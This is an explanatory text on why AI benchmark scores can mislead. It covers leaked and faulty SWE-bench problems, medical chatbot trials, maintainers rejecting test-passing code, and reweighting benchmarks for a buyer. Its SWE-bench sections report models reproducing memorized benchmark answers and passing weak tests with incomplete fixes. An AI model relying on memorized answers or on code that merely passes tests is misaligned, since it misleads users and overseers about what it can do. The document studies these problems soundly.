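SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, some of them defective and some leaked. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the problems of an earlier version, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the score, and advised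 others to do the same.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Most of the faults were tests that reject correct solutions. For example, one problem's tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. If a model without inside knowledge failed all the faulty problems, it could score at most about 84%, so the best models may already have been near that limit.

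Models can gain inside knowledge of the benchmark's problems during training, because the projects and their repairs are public and developers often train on such code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so when given only a problem's identification number.

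OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month improvement in the best score.

The evidence that leaks occurred is strong. GPT-5 had the right answers during the questioning and could have revealed them, but OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the clearest cases by hand. How much the leaks distorted the ranking is less clear. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but did not estimate how many points each model had gained, which anyone correcting the scores would need to know.

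OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An audit with AI agents flagged 27.4% of the problems as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable.

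Part of the difference may arise because models can pass some broken problems. If 27.4% of the problems are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least some of them. Some problems are broken because their tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. Broken problems can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

### What old and narrow benchmarks are still good for

A benchmark that can no longer rank the best systems may still detect regressions (losses of performance after an update), because a score near the ceiling has plenty of room to fall. Suppose a developer updates system B from the ceiling example, and the new version fails 20 items that the old one got right but solves five that the old one got wrong. Its score falls from 98.5% to 97.0%. The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.5 points, so the 1.5-point drop is three times its standard error.

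A language model's answers can also vary by chance from one run to the next, so a developer should first learn how much variation to expect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. Leaked items are less useful for detecting the effects of an update, because a model may remember an answer even after the update has damaged the ability the item is supposed to test.

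Old benchmarks also allow comparison with past systems. Many older models can no longer be run, so their published scores may be the only record of how good they were. A high score on a saturated benchmark can still show that a current system is far better than one from five years ago. If test items have leaked, however, the newer system has probably had more chance to train on them, so part of its lead may be spurious. Outdated answers can have the opposite effect, because the newer system's up-to-date answers are marked wrong.

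Quick screening needs even less precision. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, suggests that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter. A small subset of its items may be enough. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) tested ways of evaluating models on 10 to 500 items per benchmark. With 100 items, a model that scores 60% is clearly worse than one that scores 95%, but scores of 92% and 95% are too close to separate. If items have leaked, a model that fails ones it has probably seen is a poor candidate, but a model that passes them needs another test.

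A narrow benchmark can also isolate one capability. Sentence pairs that test the words "all" and "at least" don't go out of date when facts about the world change, such as who is president. If a system does badly on a broad test of legal questions, such a test can help its developers find out whether quantifiers are part of the problem. It is less useful for this if its items have leaked into training data or if systems can answer them using shortcuts.

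A saturated or leaked benchmark is a poor basis for choosing between the leading systems, but none of these uses involves that choice. An old benchmark can show what error rate a customer should expect on current inputs only if someone has checked that the inputs have not changed. If its items have leaked, a new record is not good evidence of recent progress.

### Keeping, refreshing or retiring a benchmark

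Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. Otherwise the decision comes just after some company has taken or lost the lead, when companies have an interest in the outcome. The table gives a suggested check and response for each kind of ageing.

| Problem | Check | Response if the check finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | Look up current answers for a random sample of the questions whose answers can change | Correct the answers and mark systems' stored responses again |
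| Changed inputs | Collect a small set of current inputs by the original procedure and run several systems on both sets | Rank systems on the new inputs and keep the old set for history |
| Ceiling | Compare the leading systems item by item, and have experts inspect the items they fail | Repair faulty items and add harder ones, or retire the benchmark from comparisons of leading systems if they have mastered the task |
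| Leaked items | See whether models can reproduce items, and compare their scores on old items and on unseen ones of similar difficulty | Replace the items and stop using the old ones for ranking |

If every system scores about eight points lower on unseen items than on old ones, the unseen items may be harder. An uneven drop is more suspicious. If one system falls from 80% to 70% while another falls only from 78% to 76%, the first may have been helped more by having memorized old items. Liu and Ritter's results show that drops between old and new inputs can also be uneven without any leak, so the unseen items should be of the same kind and period as the old ones.

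Owners who keep a flawed benchmark running should publish what they know about its flaws. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, does some of this on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, where it keeps the benchmark available under the label "Flawed".

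### The cost of a replacement

When developers replace a benchmark, they can no longer compare new scores with earlier ones. Those who followed OpenAI's advice in February 2026 to stop using SWE-bench Verified gave up comparisons with 18 months of results, and OpenAI later stopped recommending the replacement too.

Old and new scores on a benchmark can stop being comparable even if the items stay the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI made major changes to the software that models use to work on SWE-bench Verified, and raised the limit on how much text they may process. Scores improved significantly. Epoch AI retested the most important models, and its default graph now leaves out all results from before the change. A reader who put old and new results on one graph would mistake some of the gain from better test software for progress in the models.

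One way to limit the loss is to run some systems on both versions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an update to the company's coding benchmark, gives scores for six systems on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The gap between the best and worst systems grew from 7.6 points to 21.6, so the new version separates these systems much better. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, while the other five stayed in the same order.

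The six systems' results still don't give a rule for converting old scores into new ones. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, below Grok 4.7, which fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. The new version also has larger tasks and stricter requirements, so the change in order may mean that the old ranking was wrong, or only that the new benchmark represents a different task.

Refreshing part of a benchmark preserves more of the record, as long as its owners have kept every system's answer to every item. They can then leave out the faulty items and recalculate the scores of systems that nobody can run any more. They can also mark the stored answers against corrected ones, though for facts that change, they have to choose the date on which an answer must be correct. If a model gave the right population of a city in 2019, a historical comparison should mark its answer as correct, but someone who wants to use the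 model today needs to know that the answer is now wrong.

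## Comparing benchmark results with results in use

Two benchmarks can rank systems in the same order and both fail to identify the most useful one. To check this, researchers have to measure the same systems on a benchmark and in use, and few have done so. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 peer-reviewed papers on language models in clinical medicine, published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which only 19, about 0.4%, were prospective randomized trials.

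A system with a good benchmark score can do poorly in use because the benchmark has the wrong data, task or metric for the application. It may also do poorly because of how people use it, for example if the hospital's doctors mumble when they dictate and nobody checks the transcripts. More representative recordings would fix only the problem with the data.

### New patients, lower scores

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A common measure for such a model is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers who checked 38,455 hospitalizations at a large academic health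 system got 0.63. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) adds that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The gap is mainly a problem of data, and testing on a wider range of hospitals would probably have given Epic's customers a better forecast of the model's performance.

The evidence on IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is harder to interpret. IBM publicized agreement with a panel of specialists as high as 96% for lung cancer. A later Korean study found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer, and about 20% for patients aged 70 and older. These results can't be compared directly with the 96% because they cover a different cancer. The 48.9% figure also rises to 65.8% if treatments that Watson listed "for consideration" count as agreement. Some of the remaining disagreement came from local guidelines and insurance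 rules, which can change the right treatment for the same patient.

Neither system is a language model, and both are older than the chatbots that people now ask about their symptoms. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases of this kind from medicine, education, software and law. They looked for cases in which scores and usefulness had diverged, so their collection shows how benchmarks mislead people but not how often.

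### Diagnosis with a chatbot's help

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models alone and with users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

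The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they were the patient. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model succeeded alone and how often it mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant, as percentages.

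| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

Participants did much worse than the models they were using, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing what to do and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. At that ratio, if a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, nearly half of the control group did.

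The ranking of the models also changed. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when tested without users, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, though the margins of error overlap. Its users still listed the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two kinds of benchmark could have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the 60% needed to pass. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in that scenario. The second benchmark was a simulation in which another language model played the patient. Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more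 often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios.

With ten scenarios, the estimates of these relationships are imprecise, and a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. The comparison across scenarios shows that scores on exam questions about meningitis don't predict how well people with a chatbot recognize meningitis, but three models are too few to show whether a model with a better exam score generally helps its users more.

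All three models date from 2024, and the researchers collected the data between August and October of that year. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or might panic.

### Where the accuracy was lost

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from this experiment to split the drop in accuracy into parts. They treat the difference between accuracy in use and accuracy on the benchmark as a sum,

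$$A_{\text{use}} - A_{\text{benchmark}} = \sum_a \Gamma_a,$$

where each $\Gamma_a$ is the change that comes from dropping one assumption of the benchmark.

The models named the correct condition 95% of the time when given a doctor's complete description. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, to 83%, when members of the public wrote the description in a single message, and by another 19 points, to 64%, when they had a conversation with the model instead. The participants' own final answers were right 34% of the time, a further drop of 30 points.

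Of the 61-point gap, 12 points come from the data, because patients' descriptions differ from doctors'. Another 19 come from the task, because holding a conversation is different from answering one complete question. The last 30 come from the users, who often failed to pick out the right suggestion. Their choice was not easy, because the models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of these were correct. A benchmark with a perfect sample of patients' messages would have removed only about a fifth of the gap, and one that also included conversations would have removed about half.

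Raman and colleagues call this split approximate, since dropping the assumptions in a different order can change the losses. Data and people are also hard to separate, because the users write the messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Doctors handle this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. The paper argues that evaluations usually begin after someone has already turned a patient's worries into a well-formed question, so they don't test this questioning.

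### Letting the model ask the questions

A much larger study suggests that better interviewing can recover some of the lost accuracy. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app, who were reporting their own symptoms, to one of five chatbots. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash instructed only to stick to health topics, so the user led the conversation. The other four questioned the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two asked the standard questions that doctors learn, and two chose their own.

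The chatbots that conducted interviews were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that let the user lead the conversation. Those that asked standard questions had the right diagnosis among their top five suggestions 77.51% of the time, compared with 72.07% for those that chose their own questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system was more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions.

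The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 participants, fewer than one in ten, who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Allowing the model to list five diagnoses also made it easier to include the right one. More importantly, they scored the model's list, not what the participant decided to do. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the UK experiment largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. But in the breakdown by Raman and colleagues, about half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a right answer, and a better interview doesn't by itself help people recognize that answer.

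Their study does show that a newer generation of model than those in the UK experiment can diagnose real people's everyday symptoms fairly well if its designers have it interview users rather than answer their questions. It also shows that the same model can give quite different results in two products, which a single benchmark score for "Gemini 2.0 Flash" would not show.

### Better notes and the same patients

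When health workers use a language model, patients' health is a better test of its value than the quality of the care plans the workers write. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, compared the plans without knowing which were which, and laboratory tests showed which patients had common conditions such as malaria.

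In Raman and colleagues' summary, the feedback led health workers to rethink their diagnoses and the tests they ordered, and the assisted notes looked better. But the health workers became no better at ordering tests for the patients who needed them. The metric failed because favourable opinions of the notes were a poor proxy for correct decisions about testing.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a larger trial in Kenya that followed patients for two weeks. It tested AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's electronic notes in the background and can intervene at points such as diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and they saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had examined the tool in live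 care at Penda Health, the chain of clinics that uses it, and several of that study's authors were from the company. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* identifies the model behind AI Consult as GPT-4o, which was also in the UK experiment.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a useful benefit or none, and the researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest. However, the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the model improved notes and the quality of decisions.

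Only about one patient in fifty had a treatment failure, so the effect of even excellent advice would have been hard to detect, and some benefits may take longer than two weeks to appear. The result therefore does not establish that ratings of the notes were a poor proxy for benefit to patients. But a buyer who looked only at those ratings would have expected a clearer improvement for patients.

Better local data wouldn't have settled this. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases from Kenya. Physicians rated the answers for accuracy, safety and suitability to the setting. Using local cases addresses the complaint that medical benchmarks come from American exams, but the study still measures the quality of answers. It also didn't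 include GPT-4o, the model used in the trial, so its scores can't be paired with the trial's results.

### Code that passes the tests

In software, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a study that changed almost nothing about a coding benchmark except its metric. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since stopped reporting, counts a repair as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In real projects, maintainers read a proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, without being told who or what had written each one. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, including GPT-5.

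The reviewers also assessed 47 of the original human repairs and approved only 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them before. Reviewers are evidently inconsistent, or stricter than before. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. After this correction, approval rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

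Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. A hospital that wanted to know how many faults an agent could repair without supervision would care much more about those failures than about style.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in minutes of human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

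| Model | According to the automated tests | According to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |

The best model on the tests was also the best according to the maintainers, so a buyer relying on the benchmark would have chosen correctly. The benchmark was less reliable for ranking the other models. GPT-5 came second on the tests but was no better than the oldest model in the maintainers' judgment, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks take people a similar amount of time, and METR trusts the overall drop more than the details.

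Several features of the study could have made the gap too large or too small. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. A check of failing changes for 27 problems found only one problem whose tests had rejected a valid repair, but METR hadn't chosen the problems at random. OpenAI's audit found many more tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI attributes such faults to developers having written the tests to check one specific change, not every possible solution. If good repairs often fail the tests, maintainers would accept more of the agents' work than METR estimated. However, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require, and this could have made the gap too small.

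The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The people and procedures around an agent might make up much of the shortfall, though this would take some of the reviewers' time. In an earlier METR study from 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, and METR thinks the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes that result a little less surprising.

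The newest model METR tested came out in September 2025. In *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an online discussion of the results, one participant objected that they missed a noticeable improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. That is a user's impression, not a review by maintainers, but METR also warned that newer models might perform differently. METR also ran its tests before Epoch AI raised scores on the benchmark by changing the test software. METR guessed that better software would raise test scores and maintainers' approval about equally, but hasn't shown this.

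The approval rate also rose with newer models, though perhaps more slowly than the test scores. METR estimated that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' approval rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So there is good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much of the work was usable, but only weak evidence that it overstated the pace of improvement.

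### The same prompt in 800 accounts

A benchmark usually sends each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations. A person's own chatbot may have access to their previous questions or search history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested how much this matters in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, a study from Cornell Tech and Stanford. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user's history.

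Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations. Asked to recommend companies, the models without a history named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts. Answers to all nine prompts varied more between people's accounts than they did without a history. This variation may be an improvement, since people have different tastes, but it means that a test without user histories misses much of what users see.

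Differences between accounts are more worrying when a question has the same right answer for everyone. Two of the prompts were medical questions from MMLU, and two came from a benchmark about ethics. On one of the medical questions, users' accounts produced all four answer choices. But Wang and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the models already varied, so answers to these four can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a typical user loses. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a user's history from other differences between a chat product and the bare model, such as hidden instructions from the company.

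To estimate the effect on a whole benchmark, they simulated ten users by adding old conversations or a personal profile to 514 MMLU questions. The spread in a model's scores across simulated users was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. They conclude that personalization could completely reorder a ranking. This could happen only if histories affect some models more than others, since an equal drop for every model would leave the order unchanged. Gemini's scores with simulated users were consistently lower than its scores without a history, so averaging over more users would not have removed the whole difference.

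The test data were unrepresentative even though every question was identical, because the input to the model includes everything that comes with the question. A better sample of questions would not fix the problem if they were still sent without any history. Adding realistic histories might, and the simulated profiles produced about as much variety as real accounts, or more. The study tested small models that are now old, so its figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current chatbots.

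### When higher scores do predict better results

Medical benchmarks have some predictive value across many models. Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and found a rank correlation of 0.59 with the models' scores on benchmarks such as MedQA. If the scores have roughly a joint normal distribution, the higher benchmark score goes with the worse clinical result in about 29% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The benchmarks agreed with one another considerably more than with clinical performance, so a model's lead on several of them is less independent evidence of its clinical performance than it seems.

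Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) call for this kind of empirical check of medical benchmarks, because a benchmark built from licensing exam questions may not represent clinical work. But the correlation covers very different models and clinical tasks, and as with the image models, it could be weaker among the few leading systems that a hospital would consider.

In one study of newer models, an advantage on exam questions carried over to real questions from clinicians. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a comparison of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialized products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models beat the specialized ones on 500 MedQA questions and on every other evaluation, including one in which clinicians rated answers to real queries.

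*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) also used real queries but reached the opposite result. Tools designed for doctors who need an answer while treating a patient could substantially outperform general models. The paper suggests that general models do well on general tests but less well on tests built for a particular setting. Each question was matched with a physician who knew the topic, which should give better judgements of accuracy but possibly worse ones of practical usefulness. Both evaluations relied on expert ratings, and neither measured what happened to patients. Because their results conflict, realistic data alone did not settle which kind of system was better.

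In *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) propose using benchmarks only to find promising models during development, and relying on other evidence, such as prospective studies, to justify using a model in care. They argue that many models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought meaningful clinical benefits.

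Another version of the abstract claims only that benchmarks often reveal "very little" about readiness. Kim and Yoon's correlation is some evidence against that, because a score that predicts clinical results moderately well is useful. The correlation is not evidence against the stronger claim that benchmarks cannot establish readiness. In the UK experiment, even a perfect score for the models alone would not have shown what users would do with their advice.

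Some systems with modest scores have brought real benefits, which also makes benchmarks harder to use as a filter. A hospital that shortlists the three highest scorers out of ten may reject the system that would have helped its patients most, and it will never find out, because only those three get a trial. Zhang and colleagues' proposal therefore works better when the score required for a trial is low, although testing more systems costs more.

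## From a score to a decision about one application

A buyer has to use evidence like this to decide whether one system suits one purpose. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure from educational and psychological testing, where examiners have long had to justify what they conclude from test results.

1. State the conclusion you want to draw from the scores.
2. List the conditions that would make it valid.
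3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

The conclusion needs careful wording, because "this system is better" can mean several things. The possible meanings form a ladder, and each higher claim relies on those below it and adds conditions of its own. (Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss claims about the limits of what any model could predict, which a buyer doesn't need.)

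| Inference | What it claims about the score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It holds for new data from the benchmark's own source | The test data are independent of the system, come independently from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Results are stable across related problems and data, and informative about other metrics |
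| Conceptualization | It holds for the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, its data represent the task's classes, and its metric reflects success |
| Decision | A buyer should act on it by a certain rule | The rule reflects the buyer's costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly, and has no harmful wider effects |

Conceptualization depends on the link Schlangen draws between a dataset and a task description, for which Freiesleben and Zezulka cite his 2021 paper, *Targeting the Benchmark*. They require the data to represent the task's classes, which is close to what Schlangen calls validation. If a system did well on five different datasets of giraffe pictures, that would support extrapolating from one to another, but not a claim about describing images in general.

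Buyers can make this step easier by choosing a narrower task. An insurance company needs to know only how well a system transcribes the company's phone calls, not speech in general. For a benchmark tied to a use like this one, Paullada and colleagues require that the examples be sufficiently representative of production. If the insurer tests the systems on its own calls, it no longer has to infer their performance on phone calls from their performance on audiobooks.

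Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the argument to a bridge, which can fail at one weak span even if the others are sound. They advise researchers to work on the weakest span, but sometimes a narrower conclusion avoids it. For ImageNet, where accuracy fell on other data but the systems mostly kept their order, they limit their claims to rankings. Rankings can also be unreliable, even within a single dataset. The Fragile Families Challenge compared 160 models for predicting outcomes such as American teenagers' school grades. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time.

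### An insurer and two transcription systems

Suppose the insurer has to choose between two transcription systems with the same scores as the two voice assistants in the earlier example. The benchmark now consists of 1,000 short clips of speech, and a transcript counts as correct if it gets every name, number and date right. Group A speaks with accents that are common in the benchmark. Group B speaks with accents found in only 2% of the clips, but it makes 30% of the insurer's calls.

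Public speech benchmarks have gaps of this sort. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), North American and British English dominate the datasets of the Open ASR Leaderboard. One of those datasets, a collection of companies' earnings calls, includes many accents. But its makers grouped the recordings by the company's country, and the speakers may come from somewhere else, as Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*.

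Accents can also affect competing systems very differently. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports tests of voice agents, which talk to customers and carry out tasks for them. On retail tasks with clean audio, xAI's agent succeeded 48% of the time and Google's 45%. With accented speech, xAI's success rate fell to 30% and Google's to 44%. OpenAI's fell from 71% to 60% but remained the highest.

The insurer wants to conclude that System 2 will get more of the insurer's clips right than System 1, which is a claim about ranking, and that it will get at least 90% of them right, which is a claim about absolute score. At first sight the benchmark contradicts the ranking claim, since System 1 leads by 93.9% to 92.9%.

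### Reweighting the benchmark

To match the insurer's mix of callers, each clip from group B should count $0.30/0.02 = 15$ times and each clip from group A $0.70/0.98 \approx 0.71$ times.

| Group | Clips in benchmark | Share of insurer's calls, % | Weight per clip | System 1, % right | System 2, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 980 | 70 | 0.71 | 95 | 93 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 90 |
| Both, reweighted | 1,000 | 100 | | 78.5 | 92.1 |

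System 2 now leads by 13.6 points, but the new estimates are much less precise than the old ones. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on evaluating language model systems, gives as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{20 \times 15^2 + 980 \times 0.714^2} \approx 200,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of clip $i$. The 1,000 clips are worth roughly as much as 200 clips drawn at random from the insurer's own mix.

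Even 200 is slightly too high for System 1, because the formula uses only the weights, not the uncertainty in each group's score. The system's 40% for group B comes from only 20 clips, so its standard error is about 11 points. Group B carries 30% of the weight, and this alone gives the reweighted score a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the original average. A score from 200 ordinary clips would have a standard error of 2.9 points.

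*Causal Judge Evaluation* also recommends checking how much of the total weight falls on the most heavily weighted item. Here that share is 1.5%, so no single clip dominates. However, one wrong reference transcript for group B could shift a system's score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.1 points in the original average.

System 2's lead is large even allowing for this uncertainty. It is more than three times its standard error, which is about 3.9 points if the two systems' results are treated as independent. But System 2's score of 92.1% has a margin of about 4 points either way. The reweighted benchmark therefore gives some support to the ranking but doesn't settle whether System 2 would reach 90%.

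Reweighting doesn't always change the choice. Beck and colleagues tested 12 freely available systems on role-played customer service calls in 14 English accents. When the same software segmented the recordings for every system, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest average word error rate, 8.3%, but came fifth on Indian English, with 10.3% against 9.4% for Phi-4. For a firm with 70% general American callers and 30% Indian callers, the weighted error rates are about 6.6% for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, 6.8% for Parakeet v3 and 7.2% for Phi-4. Parakeet v3 overtakes Qwen3-ASR only when Indian callers make up more than about 45%. The differences are small, though, and only 13 speakers supplied the Indian English.

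### When reweighting fails

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) presents a more general way to reweight a benchmark. The user writes simple rules that sort inputs into kinds, for example by whether a product review contains the word "not". A program then reweights the labelled benchmark data to match the mix of kinds in unlabelled data from the application. In one test on reviews, the method closely estimated falls in accuracy of up to 23 points. But the method depends on conditions that an insurer would have to check.

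Reweighting fails most seriously when the benchmark has no examples of a kind of input that the application receives. A reweighted error rate is a weighted average of the error rates for the kinds of input in the benchmark, so it cannot be higher than the worst of them. If a system's error rate is at most 10% on every kind in the benchmark, no set of weights can produce a forecast of 38%.

*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compares published results on clean LibriSpeech audiobooks with results on recordings from 57 Nepali participants. Two of the strongest systems, Conformer Large and Whisper Large, had word error rates of about 2–3% on LibriSpeech and about 38% on the Nepali recordings. Part of the increase may come from differences in recording and transcription rather than from accent. A firm with Nepali callers would still need to test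 a system on recordings of such callers.

Leaving one kind of data out of a test can also change the ranking. In Beck and colleagues' results, Whisper Large v3 has a lower average error rate than the older v2, about 15% compared with 16%. That lead depends on Indian English, where v2 got 33.0% of words wrong and v3 only 11.9%. Without that accent, the averages would be 14.7% for v2 and 15.3% for v3, and v2 would appear better.

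Reweighting can also go wrong because of how the user sorts the inputs. Sorting by accent, age, type of phone and topic at once would leave most combinations with no clips, since group B has only 20 in total. Chen and colleagues therefore have users select the features that matter. A user who leaves out an important one gets a biased estimate. If the benchmark's speakers used headsets and the insurer's customers call from cars, weighting by accent won't correct for the noise. It also won't help if the insurer wants "double five" where the reference transcripts have "55".

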